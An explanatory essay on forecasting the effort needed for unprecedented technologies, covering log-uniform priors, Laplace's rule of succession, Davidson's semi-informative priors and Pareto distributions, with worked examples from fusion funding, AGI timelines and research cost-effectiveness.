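# Log-uniform and decaying priors over the effort needed for unprecedented technologies

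## Forecasting the effort an unbuilt technology will need

Governments, companies and charities often have to decide whether to pay for research on a technology that nobody has built. To decide well, they need some idea of how much work remains, but for some technologies nobody knows this even to within a factor of ten. Some forecasters therefore spread their probability over the whole range of plausible amounts, from modest to enormous, instead of making a single best estimate. They then revise this initial distribution, called a prior, as effort goes in without success. A log-uniform prior gives every tenfold increase in effort the same probability, between a lower and an upper bound. A decaying prior has no upper bound, and beyond some point it gives each further tenfold increase less probability than the one before. Forecasters can measure effort in money, researcher-years, calendar time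 or computation.

Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote in a 2014 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford that giving a laptop to every child would be hard, but a planner could estimate the cost fairly well. Cotton-Barratt saw no comparable way to estimate the effort needed to build an economically efficient fusion reactor or a machine superintelligence, or to prove or disprove the Goldbach conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes).

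Effort is easier to predict for repetitive work than for research. A proofreader who has timed a few pages can predict the time for a 100,000-word book quite accurately, because the slow pages and the quick ones average out. Each research question needs to be answered only once, so the forecaster has no such average to rely on. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, the economist Nicholas Wu (2026) similarly distinguishes exercises, where the method is clear from the start, from problems, where the solver must first find one. One of Wu's examples of a problem is building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. A computer scientist trying to build it may not know which design to use or how large the system would have to be.

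An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so $1 million and $1 billion are three orders of magnitude apart. A logarithmic scale gives every factor of ten the same length, so $1 million, $10 million and $100 million are evenly spaced. Cotton-Barratt calls uncertainty radical when, for any amount X, the forecaster puts no more than 30% probability on the answer lying between X and 10X. Even a thousandfold range can therefore hold at most 90% of the probability.

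Fusion companies' estimates of the funding they need show how widely such forecasts can vary. In the Fusion Industry Association's 2026 survey, firms estimated that they would need between $100 million and $10.9 billion for a commercially viable power plant, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn* (2026). In the previous year's survey, firms' estimates of the additional money they needed to bring their first pilot plants online ranged from $3 million to $12.5 billion, a factor of about 4,000, according to World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report*. Some of that spread exists because the firms are building different machines and are at different stages, so it is only a loose guide to how uncertain any one forecaster should be.

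### The threshold model

To reason about such cases, Cotton-Barratt assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty, D. Effort brings no benefit until the total reaches D, at which point the problem is completely solved. In hindsight, a graph of success against total effort would be a single step from zero to one. Beforehand, the graph of expected success is a smooth rising curve only because the forecaster does not know where the step lies.

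Economists had been using this model for decades. *Risky R & D with Rivalry* (Kamien and Schwartz, 1974) describes a firm that does not know how much cumulative effort its project requires. It represents the firm's beliefs by a function F(z), the probability that the project will be complete once effort reaches z. In *Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985), the firm has to travel an unknown distance to reach a prize and earns nothing on the way.

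A project can be worth starting even when its expected cost exceeds its value, because the firm can stop if the work proves too hard. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) gives an example. The first phase of a project costs $1 and has an even chance of finishing the job. Otherwise, a second phase costing $4 is needed. The finished project is worth $2.80. The expected cost is $3, so a planner who looks only at the average rejects the project. But a firm that pays for the first phase and stops if it fails has an expected profit of 40 cents (half of $2.80, minus $1). Pindyck separates uncertainty about a project's difficulty from uncertainty about the price of labour or materials. A firm can learn about prices by waiting, but it has to work on the project to learn how hard it is.

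The threshold model leaves out luck, among other things. Two equally good teams with equal budgets may finish years apart, in which case there seems to be no single D for the forecaster to be uncertain about. This matters less for forecasting than one might think. The number of rolls it takes to get a six with a fair die is pure chance, yet an observer can treat that number as fixed in advance but unknown, and every probability stays the same. Grossman and Shapiro make the equivalent point about research in a footnote. A model in which breakthroughs arrive by chance matches their model of an unknown distance, as long as the chance of a breakthrough is the rate of progress multiplied by a term that depends only on the progress so far.

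Uneven resources are a bigger problem. The model counts a million dollars spent on a dead end the same as a million spent on a sound approach, although the first achieves less. In Wu's version of the problem, no amount of effort on a flawed approach succeeds. A solver who fails cannot tell whether the approach was flawed or the problem was hard, and does best by alternating between new ideas and ones abandoned earlier. The chance of success then depends on how the solver has divided the effort as well as on the total. Cotton-Barratt believed that allowing for luck and uneven resources would not change expectations much, but gave no proof and left the question to be examined later.

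Whether fusion counts as "solved" depends on whether one means a laboratory result or a plant that sells electricity at a profit. One machine in the world has achieved net fusion energy, getting more energy out of the fuel than went into it, according to *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), a post for a company that hopes to build the next. No fusion startup had reached breakeven by June 2026, according to *17 fusion startups have now raised over $100M each* (The Next Web, 2026). A forecaster can give each milestone its own D, provided that the milestone is clear from the outset.

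### Priors, updates and hazards

Someone who has lost a document might be 80% sure that it is in a desk with eight drawers, but have no idea which drawer. Each drawer then gets a probability of 10%, and the remaining 20% covers everywhere else. These probabilities are the person's prior. They describe the person's degree of belief, since the document is already in one place or another.

The owner opens the first drawer and finds nothing. That drawer's probability drops from 10% to zero, and the owner scales up the others by the same factor so that they again add to 100%. Each unopened drawer goes from 1/10 to 1/9, and "everywhere else" goes from 2/10 to 2/9. This update on failure works the same way in the threshold model. Effort z without success rules out every difficulty up to z, and the probabilities of the remaining difficulties are all scaled up by the same factor.

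The hazard is the chance that the next step succeeds, given that all the earlier ones have failed. Here it is 1/10 for the first drawer, 1/9 for the second, and 1/4 for the seventh, after six empty drawers. Over the same six failures, the chance that the document is in the desk drops from 80% to 50%, by the formula in Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes*. The psychologists Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) note in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* that people find it counterintuitive for the next attempt to become more likely to succeed while the search as a whole becomes less likely to.

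The example is closer to research of unknown difficulty if each drawer takes ten times as long to search as the one before, so that the first takes one minute, the second ten and the third a hundred. The hazard per drawer still rises from 1/10 to 1/9 to 1/8, but the hazard per minute falls from 1/10 in the first drawer to an average of 1/90 in the second and 1/800 in the third. The drawers now stand for orders of magnitude of effort and the minutes for dollars or researcher-years, and equal probabilities per drawer amount to a rough log-uniform prior. After a long run of failures, a forecaster with this prior can think it quite likely that the next tenfold increase in effort will succeed and very unlikely that the next dollar will.

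The shape of the prior determines whether the hazard rises or falls with each unit of effort. It can therefore settle whether a program should continue, apart from any forecast of when it will succeed. Kamien and Schwartz assumed that the hazard never falls, and found that a firm which starts a project should plan to spend more and more on it until somebody succeeds or the planning period ends. They added that this result might not hold if the firm eventually grew pessimistic. Grossman and Shapiro analyzed both cases. If the hazard never falls, a firm that starts a project should finish it, because its prospects never get worse. If the hazard falls for a while, the best plan may be to abandon the project at some point.

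### Whether, how much and when

Discussions of future technologies often conflate three questions: whether the technology is possible, how much effort it needs, and when people will have spent that effort. In an April 2026 fact sheet, the director of ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds high-risk energy research, said the question was "no longer whether fusion is possible" but how fast fusion power would reach the grid (ARPA-E, 2026). The remark leaves out the question of effort, but any answer about timing depends on some view of how much work is left.

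Cotton-Barratt's follow-up essay, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), gives two examples that show the difference between whether a technology is possible and how much effort it would need. A perpetual motion machine is probably impossible on any budget. Sending people to other stars may well be possible, but even the lowest plausible cost is far beyond anything spent so far. Nobody has done either, so the record of failure alone can't distinguish the two cases. Many models assume an answer to whether a project is possible. Kamien and Schwartz, for instance, assume that enough resources will always complete it. In the desk example, this would mean being certain from the start that the document is in one of the drawers.

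When a technology arrives depends on how budgets change as well as on how much effort it needs. If a technology will take a total of ten times the effort spent on it to date, the work will take about 47 years if that running total grows by 5% a year, but about ten if it grows by 25%. A forecaster who knew exactly how much effort was needed could therefore still be wrong about the date by decades. Budgets can change quickly, as they have in private fusion. Of the $14.24 billion that fusion firms have reported since the annual survey began in 2021, they raised $4.48 billion in the twelve months to July 2026.

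The survey's respondents also agree far more about dates than about costs. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) reports that 71% of the 56 firms expect the first fusion plant to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s. Their estimates of the money required, however, differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Perhaps each firm expects to raise whatever its own design needs, or perhaps the firms relied little on estimates of effort when they chose a date. Either way, their agreement on timing is weak evidence that anyone knows how hard the problem is.

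### Who uses these priors

One use of such forecasts is choosing which research to fund. In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt estimates the value of an extra dollar from the annual benefit of a solution, the annual spending on the problem, and the chance of success over some range of further effort. For fusion, he assumed a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending had grown a hundredfold. The annual benefit is 200 times the annual spending. Multiplying 200 by the 50% chance and dividing by 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, gives about $22 of benefit to society for each extra dollar.

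The inputs were illustrative guesses, and Cotton-Barratt called for better ones. The result depends only weakly on the least certain input, the range of spending over which the chance of success is spread, because the range enters through its logarithm. Spreading the 50% chance over a ten-thousandfold increase in spending instead of a hundredfold one would only halve the answer, to about $11. But if the estimate of the benefit or of current spending is off by some factor, the answer is off by the same factor. Cotton-Barratt's *Project overview* (2015) lists research on neglected diseases and medical research as a whole among the method's later applications.

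The other main use is in forecasting AI. In December 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, announced a working paper on AGI by Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen. According to the announcement, MIRI's *New Paper*, they argued for a Pareto distribution, the simplest decaying prior, over the time until people have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI needs. They did not try to predict when AGI itself would arrive.

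*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, treats the question at much greater length. Davidson imagines someone isolated since 1956, when AI research began as a field, who learns each year only how much time, labour and computation have gone into the research and that AGI does not yet exist. Davidson assigns probability distributions to the amount of each input AGI would require, keeps some weight on the possibility that it can never be built, and updates on the failures up to 2020. The central estimate is about an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, with other defensible assumptions giving 1% to 18%. Davidson deliberately excludes all evidence of how close existing systems had come to AGI, and intends the figure as a starting point for readers to adjust using that evidence.

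## The log-uniform prior and how it updates

A forecaster who does not know a technology's difficulty to within a factor of ten can still plot their beliefs about it as a curve, with difficulty on a logarithmic scale. Cotton-Barratt expects the curve to be smooth, because someone this uncertain has no reason to think $3 billion much more likely than $2 billion or $4 billion. It will usually have a single peak, unless the forecaster has several distinct routes to success in mind. It must also be wide, because a narrow curve would mean the forecaster knew the order of magnitude.

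Drawing the exact curve takes a lot of work, and whoever draws it might still not trust the result. Cotton-Barratt therefore replaces the curve with a flat-topped box, the log-uniform prior. The box runs from x, the smallest effort at which success is plausible, to y, the largest effort the problem could plausibly need, and difficulties outside it get no probability. In the essay's illustration, the box is never wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range, but it fits badly at the edges, where the smooth curve tapers off and the box stops abruptly. The box has to end somewhere because a curve that stayed flat forever would have an infinite area, and probabilities must add up to 100%.

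The flat top can be justified as a convenient approximation, because a wide, smooth curve is close to flat over any short stretch and a flat line makes the arithmetic easy. Forecasters can accept this without accepting the stronger claim that complete ignorance requires a prior with no preferred scale.

### The formulas

On a scale of natural logarithms (written ln), the box is ln(y/x) wide. Its area must equal 1, so its height is 1/ln(y/x). The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is the share of the box that lies to the left of z:

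chance of success by z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

If effort reaches z without success, the forecaster removes everything to the left of z and scales up the rest, as with the desk drawers. What remains is another flat box, running from z to y. A log-uniform prior therefore stays log-uniform after any amount of failure, and once effort has passed x, the value of x no longer matters. The hazard for the next unit of effort is

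hazard after failing up to z = 1 / (z · ln(y/z))

This is the product of two terms. The first, 1/z, is the distance that one more unit of effort covers on the logarithmic scale. It shrinks as z grows, because each additional unit is a smaller fraction of the total. The second, 1/ln(y/z), is the height of the remaining box. It grows with each failure, because the same total probability is spread over a narrower range.

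Suppose a forecaster thinks that a technology will cost between $100 million and $10 trillion. That range covers five orders of magnitude, and a log-uniform prior gives each one a probability of 20%. The forecaster therefore starts with a 40% probability that researchers will succeed by the time they have spent $10 billion. If they spend that much without succeeding, three orders of magnitude remain, and the probability of each rises to one third.

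| Total spent without success | Chance, at the outset, of success by then | Chance that the next $1 billion succeeds | Chance that the next doubling succeeds | Chance that the next tenfold increase succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0% | 21% | 6% | 20% |
| $1 billion | 20% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 25% |
| $10 billion | 40% | 1.4% | 10% | 33% |
| $100 billion | 60% | 0.2% | 15% | 50% |
| $1 trillion | 80% | 0.04% | 30% | 100% |

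As spending continues without success, the next doubling or tenfold increase in cumulative spending becomes more likely to produce the technology, while the next billion dollars becomes less likely to. The forecaster's median estimate of the total cost also rises, from about $32 billion at the outset to about $320 billion after $10 billion of failure.

The average cost is initially about $870 billion, some 27 times the even-odds figure, and 90% of it comes from the cases in which the technology costs more than $1 trillion. A single "expected cost" from such a prior therefore depends mostly on the upper limit of its range.

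The update uses only the fact that z units of effort have not been enough. People usually learn more than that from working on a problem, and in Wu's model they must also track how they divided the effort among approaches.

### Why the hazard climbs near the upper bound

The hazard per dollar falls until z = y/e, about 37% of the upper bound, where z · ln(y/z) is largest, and then rises. In the example, the minimum is at $3.7 trillion, where the next $1 billion has a 0.03% chance of success. Beyond that point, the remaining range narrows so quickly that 1/ln(y/z) grows faster than 1/z shrinks. The chance of success for the next $1 billion rises to 0.1% at $9 trillion and 1% at $9.9 trillion. At about $9.93 trillion, the next $1 billion is as likely to succeed as it was when researchers had spent only $10 billion. The hazard rises without limit as spending approaches $10 trillion.

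This climb comes from the forecaster's decision to rule out every difficulty above $10 trillion, not from anything about research. After $9.9 trillion of failure, the answer has to lie in the last $100 billion. Falk and colleagues describe the same reasoning in a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes is sure that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl, so each empty bust raises the chance that the next one holds it, until the sixth is certain to. Someone who started out only 50% confident that the pearl was in any of the busts would, after five empty ones, give the sixth a one-in-seven chance.

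A real forecaster would sooner doubt the $10 trillion limit than expect success just before reaching it. Suppose the forecaster puts 90% of the probability on costs within the range and keeps 10% for the possibility that the technology costs more than $10 trillion or cannot be built at all. The hazard per dollar then falls throughout the range instead of rising near the limit, and the last $1 billion before $10 trillion has a less than 0.01% chance of success. The hard limit distorts the forecast mostly late in a program. After $1 trillion of failure, the next tenfold increase in spending is certain to succeed under the hard limit, but has a 64% chance with the 10% reserve. After $10 billion, the chances are 33% and 28%.

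It has a subtler effect early on. Cotton-Barratt's test for radical uncertainty allows no more than 30% probability on any tenfold range. The forecaster in the example passes the test at first, with 20% on each order of magnitude, but fails it after $10 billion has been spent, with 33% on each remaining one. The forecaster has become more confident about the scale of the problem after learning only that the work so far has failed.

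Cotton-Barratt suggested a simple correction for problems that may be impossible, in reply to a reader of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a version of the 2014 essay posted for discussion. The forecaster uses the box to estimate the value of working on the problem if it is solvable, then multiplies that estimate by the current probability that it is solvable, which falls with each failure.

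### Logarithmic returns and where to spend money

Before any work begins, a log-uniform prior gives every doubling of total effort within the box the same chance of success. In the example, going from $1 billion to $2 billion has a 6% chance of solving the problem, and so does going from $1 trillion to $2 trillion. Expected success therefore grows with the logarithm of spending. For a single problem, returns are logarithmic only in expectation, because the actual returns come all at once. Cotton-Barratt separately claims that whole fields, which contain many problems of different difficulty, may produce roughly logarithmic returns that people can observe afterwards.

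For a funder, the main consequence is that an extra dollar achieves more on a neglected problem. Cotton-Barratt writes the chance that an extra dollar solves the problem as k/z, where z is the amount already spent, k = p/ln(y/z), and p is the chance of success by the time total effort reaches y. If two problems have the same k, and people have spent $10 million on one and $10 billion on the other, an extra dollar is a thousand times more likely to solve the first. Multiplying k/z by B, the annual benefit of a solution, gives the extra dollar's expected annual benefit, kB/z. The factors k, B and 1/z correspond to tractability, scale and neglectedness, which the charity evaluator GiveWell and the careers charity 80,000 Hours had used informally to compare causes.

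The same expression gives a rule for when to stop spending. A funder who keeps a dollar for a year earns interest on it. Spending it now gives a k/z chance of having the solution a year sooner, which is worth one year's benefit, B. The funder should therefore keep spending until kB/z falls to the interest rate, i. If the rate is 3% and there is an even chance of success before total effort grows a thousandfold, the funder should stop when total spending is roughly twice the annual benefit. In the running example, with $10 billion already spent, an extra dollar is worth spending if the technology would bring in more than about $2.1 billion a year. The rule assumes a single funder who can freely move research from one year to the next.

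One objection is that the hazard is plainly wrong in the short run. Nobody thinks that another $100 today could produce a working fusion plant today, but the formula gives this a small positive chance. Cotton-Barratt accepts this but argues that it matters little for funding, because most of the value of extra money comes from bringing a later success forward. Suppose fusion researchers would reach the threshold in a year when they spend $5 billion. If an extra dollar now doesn't change what other funders do, it brings success forward by one five-billionth of a year, or about six thousandths of a second. If the solution is worth $1,000 billion a year, getting it that much sooner is worth $200. The calculation requires a reasonable estimate of the chance of success over the coming years, but not an accurate hazard for today.

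According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Open Philanthropy has written that it assumes logarithmic returns to its grantmaking by default, though the model it cites is for whole fields. For GiveWell, it had earlier used a curve on which returns diminish more slowly. Doubling spending on that curve cuts the value of the next dollar by 23%, compared with 50% under logarithmic returns. The logarithmic curve describes ignorance about difficulty, so a funder who knows more about how returns diminish can use a better one.

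### The hundredfold range of tractability

Thomas Kwa (2022) argues in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* that problems may differ less in tractability than people tend to assume, if a doubling of effort is the natural unit. Kwa defines tractability as the share of a problem that one doubling of resources would solve in expectation, and takes 10% as a baseline. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, about a thousand times the resources, for an expected 10% of a solution. Kwa thinks most problems that are solvable in principle are easier than that, and that even a Mars colony would have much better odds with a thousand times the resources. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be solved by a single doubling, and people rarely find such a problem unsolved. Most problems should therefore lie within a factor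 of ten of the baseline in either direction. If one cause is 300 times larger than another, a difference in tractability is unlikely to offset the difference in size.

In the box model, the chance that the next doubling succeeds after a failure is about 0.3 divided by the number of orders of magnitude that remain. With three orders remaining, the chance is 10%, which is Kwa's baseline. To get down to 1%, the forecaster would have to spread the probability evenly over the next thirty orders of magnitude. That is far more than any budget could span, so a wide range alone can hardly make a problem that intractable.

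Doubt about whether the problem is solvable at all can easily push the chance of success far below the baseline. With three orders of magnitude left and only a 1% chance that success lies anywhere in them, the next doubling has a 0.1% chance, a hundredth of the baseline. Kwa's argument excludes such cases by assumption, since it applies only to problems that are solvable in theory, that somebody has a plan for attacking, and that have roughly logarithmic returns. Teleportation fails the first two conditions, since the laws of physics may forbid it and nobody knows where to begin. Clearing a backyard full of trash fails the third, because the effort required is roughly proportional to the amount of trash.

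In the discussion that followed, one reader tried to build a counterexample from mathematical problems, which could take a high-school student anything from ten hours to more than 100,000, but failed and was convinced by Kwa's argument. Another comment argued that because the student doesn't know in advance how hard the problem is, after 100 hours without success they should usually put the chance of solving it in the next 100 hours somewhere between 1% and 100%. One reply was that a student who had tried every available method, and could not learn new ones, might reasonably go below 1%. Both positions seem right, because the student who has run out of methods has learned something about the difficulty. The hundredfold range is a good default when a funder knows very little about a problem, but it doesn't justify dismissing specific evidence that the problem is hopeless.

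### When the forecaster knows more about the edges

Cotton-Barratt's essay describes two situations in which someone very uncertain about difficulty should still not use a flat box. In the first, the problem has a large predictable part as well as an unknown one. Suppose the technology in the running example needs a $5 billion plant on top of research that costs somewhere between $100 million and $10 trillion. The total must then be at least $5.1 billion. Research has a 20% chance of costing less than $1 billion, so a fifth of the probability falls on totals between $5.1 billion and $6 billion, a tiny stretch of the logarithmic scale. The curve looks roughly flat only at much larger totals.

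A known minimum can reverse the advice to favour neglected problems. Cotton-Barratt gave the example of a COVID vaccine in a comment on Kwa's essay. The problem included distributing doses to billions of people, so going from $1 million to $2 million had no appreciable chance of solving it, whereas going from $100 billion to $200 billion did. Yet under the usual advice, the first few dollars would have been extraordinarily valuable, because nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for the disease when it appeared. Neglect can also be a warning sign. Another reader had looked into helping people adapt to extreme heat and found no organizations to fund.

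In the second, opposite situation, a slow method is sure to work and the only question is whether a faster one exists. If brute force would solve the problem for $1 trillion, the 20% probability the forecaster had given to costs between $1 trillion and $10 trillion moves to a spike at $1 trillion. Below the spike, returns are still roughly logarithmic. Unlike the certainty that an arbitrary upper bound creates, the certainty of success at $1 trillion is real, provided the money goes into the slow method rather than a search for shortcuts.

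### Choosing x and y

Cotton-Barratt expects people to find the width of the box easier to judge than the shape parameter of a Pareto distribution, because it is closer to how they usually think. The lower bound should reflect how hard the problem would have seemed before work started, which is difficult to reconstruct in hindsight. But a forecaster who cares only about further effort can ignore the lower bound once spending has passed it. The upper bound always matters, and few people have a clear idea of the most an unbuilt technology could cost.

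*Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems*, which Cotton-Barratt posted in December 2014, offers a way around this. The forecaster picks a middling probability of success, perhaps between 20% and 80%, and estimates how many times the effort to date it would take to reach it, instead of looking for a maximum. For fusion, Cotton-Barratt guessed a 50% chance of success by 100 times past effort. The hazard for the next dollar is then the same as in a box that ends at 10,000 times past effort with success guaranteed, because half of the probability spread over half of the width on a log scale gives the same height. The forecaster does not have to decide what happens after the first hundredfold increase.

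Cotton-Barratt also applied the method to a treatment that would stop most of the ageing processes in cells. Ten times the past effort seemed too little for a 20% chance of success, and 10,000 times seemed more than enough, so Cotton-Barratt chose 300, roughly the geometric mean. The third guess was that a political campaign to let many more people emigrate from poor countries had a 30% chance of success by 400 times past effort. These guesses imply that the next doubling of effort has about a 7.5% chance of success for fusion, 3.5% for emigration and 2.4% for ageing. These chances are close together, as Kwa's argument implies they should be, but this is weak support for the argument because one person made all three guesses.

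The method is meant only for problems that people could plausibly solve within a decade or two, even if they probably won't. Its final answers can also be unstable. Cotton-Barratt's earlier estimate of the value of anti-ageing research, made for a conference talk, was a couple of orders of magnitude more optimistic. Since the guess about remaining effort affects the answer only weakly, most of the gap probably came from the guesses about benefits and current spending.

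## Decaying priors, from Laplace's rule to the Pareto distribution

Forecasters usually reach a decaying prior indirectly, by assuming that every year of research has the same unknown chance of success. The best-known method of this kind comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who used it to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the past n days. Using the past frequency as the estimate gives 100%, which is too confident after three sunrises. Laplace instead assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance p of failing to rise each day, and that p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each sunrise makes high values of p less likely. After n sunrises, the chance that the sun fails to rise the next day is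 1/(n + 2), as if the observer had seen one sunrise and one failure before starting to count.

The same arithmetic works for a technology that researchers have failed to build for n years, with each year as one trial. Davidson applies it to AGI. Counting from 1956, researchers had failed for 64 years by the end of 2020, so the rule gives the next year a 1/66 chance of success. The chance that all 16 years to the end of 2036 fail is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which cancels to 65/81, or 80%, so the chance of AGI by then is 20%.

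Davidson sets out this calculation to reject it. Before the first year of research, n is zero, and the rule gives a 50% chance of success in that year and a 91% chance within the first ten years. Ambitious research rarely succeeds that fast, and people knew this in 1956. The rule's later forecasts are also too optimistic, because the run of failures is the only reason for doubt they take into account. Someone who had also been doubtful at the start would give a figure lower than 20%.

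The rule also depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. It gives the first trial a 50% chance of success however short it is, so shorter trials raise the forecast chance of early success. The chance of success in the first ten years is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. This fault fades much sooner than the rule's optimism. By 2020, the forecast chance of success in the next 16 years is about 20% with any of the three trial lengths.

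Davidson's later post, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, applies the rule to the Gherkin, a London tower. When the tower was completed in 2003, the rule would have given it a 50% chance of collapsing within a year. After it had stood for 19 years, the rule would still have given it a 1 in 21 chance of collapsing in the following year. The rule does better when the length of the record is the main evidence. Davidson finds it plausible for predicting how long Christianity will last, since the best reason to expect a long future is that it has already lasted 2,000 years.

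### First-trial probability and virtual successes

Davidson's repair keeps the constant, unknown chance per trial but replaces Laplace's flat prior over p with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Two numbers determine the curve. The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance that the very first trial succeeds. The number of virtual successes, v, sets how firmly the forecaster holds to that starting estimate. The forecaster reasons as if they had already seen v successes in vN trials. After n real failures, the tally is v successes in vN + n trials, so

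chance that the next trial succeeds = v / (vN + n) = 1 / (N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case with N = 2 and v = 1. In the second form of the formula, N represents the forecaster's initial doubt, and n/v represents the doubt added by failure.

For AGI, Davidson's central choice is N = 300, based on how long other ambitious research took, with v = 1. After 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1/(300 + 64) = 1/364. The chance of 16 more failures is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which cancels to 363/379, or 95.8%. That leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, about a fifth of Laplace's figure. (Davidson's overall estimate of 8% is higher because it also counts trials in researchers and computation.)

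Nearly all of the difference comes from N. In 1956, the same forecaster would have given AGI a 5.1% chance of arriving in the first 16 years, so 64 years of failure lowered the 16-year forecast by only about one percentage point. With one virtual success, the forecaster gives even odds of success within the first N − 1 trials, here 299 years, so 64 years of failure are not very surprising. Davidson concludes that the failures up to 2020 are weak evidence against AGI arriving soon. Anyone who uses this model and puts the 16-year chance far below 5% must have expected from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

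The repair also deals with the arbitrary length of a trial, if the forecaster chooses N to fit a claim about a fixed period. Suppose the claim is that the first 20 years had a 10% chance of success. Switching from years to months then gives twelve times as many trials, each about a twelfth as likely to succeed, so the forecast barely changes.

The effect of v is easiest to see from a first-trial probability of 1/100.

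| Virtual successes | Chance for the next year after 50 failures | Chance for the next year after 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/600 | 1/1,100 |
| 0.5 | 1/200 | 1/300 |
| 1 | 1/150 | 1/200 |
| 2 | 1/125 | 1/150 |
| 10 | 1/105 | 1/110 |

Davidson chose v by asking which of these updates looked reasonable. If the annual chance is 1 in 100, 50 failures in a row are unremarkable, so a drop to 1/600 seems too large. A run of 100 failures would happen only about 37% of the time, so a drop to just 1/110 seems too small. Davidson settled on a range of 0.5 to 1 for v. With an infinite v, a forecaster who started with a 1/300 annual chance would still expect 1/300 after 10,000 years of failure.

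This is a judgment by eye, but it matters little for near-term forecasts. With N = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 3.6% if v is 0.5 and 5.1% if v is 10. Long-term forecasts are more sensitive to it. With one virtual success, there is a 20% chance that AGI takes more than 1,200 years of effort and a 3% chance that it takes more than 10,000. With half a virtual success, those chances are 33% and 12%.

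In the discussion of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer of Davidson's report, one reader objected that research has no clear-cut first trial, and that the chance of success on such a trial could not be used to infer the chances on all later trials. Another participant replied that the first-trial probability and the past cases it is based on affect the result much more than the assumption that trials are identical.

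In an appendix, Davidson describes a way to do without real trials. The formula implies a probability for every possible number of trials that success might take, and these probabilities form a beta-geometric distribution. A forecaster can adopt this distribution directly as a prior over difficulty, which suits the threshold model. But Davidson acknowledges that the forecaster then has no particular reason to choose it over another curve of similar shape.

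### Why an unknown hazard gives a long tail

If researchers had a known 1% chance of success each year, the chance of continued failure would halve every 69 years, however long they had already been trying. If this annual chance, or hazard, is unknown, repeated failure lowers the estimate of it. Suppose a forecaster gives equal probability to annual hazards of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. At first, next year's chance of success is the average of the three, 3.7%. After 64 failures, the forecaster has all but ruled out the 10% hazard, which would produce such a long run only about once in 850 times. The 0.1% hazard now has 64% of the probability, and next year's chance of success is 0.43%.

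The forecaster in this example has learned that the research was probably hard all along, but the research itself has become no harder. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) makes the same point with a radioactive atom of unknown half-life. The longer the atom survives, the longer an observer should expect it to last, even though the atom itself has not changed.

Ord also works out the case in which the hazard is equally likely to take any value between zero and some maximum K. Each possible hazard k gives an exponential curve, e^(−kz), for the chance of failing up to effort z. Averaging these curves gives

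chance of no success by z = (1 − e^(−Kz)) / (Kz)

When z is large, the exponential term is negligible and the chance of continued failure is close to 1/(Kz), so doubling the effort halves that chance. This is a power law, which falls far more slowly than any exponential curve.

The long tail comes entirely from hazards near zero. Ord shows that if the hazard is certain to exceed some positive minimum, the tail eventually becomes exponential. In the example with three hazards, the chance of success next year falls to 0.11% after 500 years and can never go below 0.1%, so the forecaster eventually stops learning from failure. Using a power law that continues forever therefore means assuming that the problem could be arbitrarily hard. The beta distribution allows this, and a smaller v lengthens the tail by putting more weight near zero.

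A commenter on Davidson's post about Laplace's rule objected that technology improves, so later years of research should have a better chance of success than earlier ones. Ord's results suggest that this need not remove the long tail. If the hazard rises in proportion to time, but the forecaster has the same uncertainty about its scale, the chance of continued failure eventually falls as 1/z² instead of 1/z. Forecasters would still become less hopeful about the next year as failures accumulated. The power law disappears if the hazard grows exponentially, as human mortality does in old age.

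### The Pareto distribution

After a very long run of failures, n/v is much larger than N, and the chance that the next trial succeeds is close to v/n. The first-trial probability no longer matters. If effort is continuous instead of divided into trials, this gives the Pareto distribution, in which the shape parameter α takes the place of v. For a forecaster who has seen effort z₀ fail,

chance that the difficulty exceeds z = (z₀/z)^α

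and the hazard at z is α/z. Davidson confirmed the match by simulation: far enough into the tail, a beta-geometric distribution with v virtual successes is almost indistinguishable from a Pareto distribution with α = v.

Setting z to 2z₀ gives the chance that the next doubling of total effort succeeds, 1 − 2^(−α). This doesn't depend on the amount already spent, so it is the same after $1 million of unsuccessful spending as after $1 trillion. The chance that the next tenfold increase succeeds, 1 − 10^(−α), is also constant.

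| α | Chance that the next doubling succeeds | Chance that the next tenfold increase succeeds | Growth in total effort needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 37% | 32-fold |
| 0.5 | 29% | 68% | fourfold |
| 1 | 50% | 90% | twofold |

Each tenfold range receives less probability than the one before it. With α = 0.5, the first holds 68%, the second 22% and the third 7%. With α = 0.2, the decline is gentler, from 37% to 23% to 15%.

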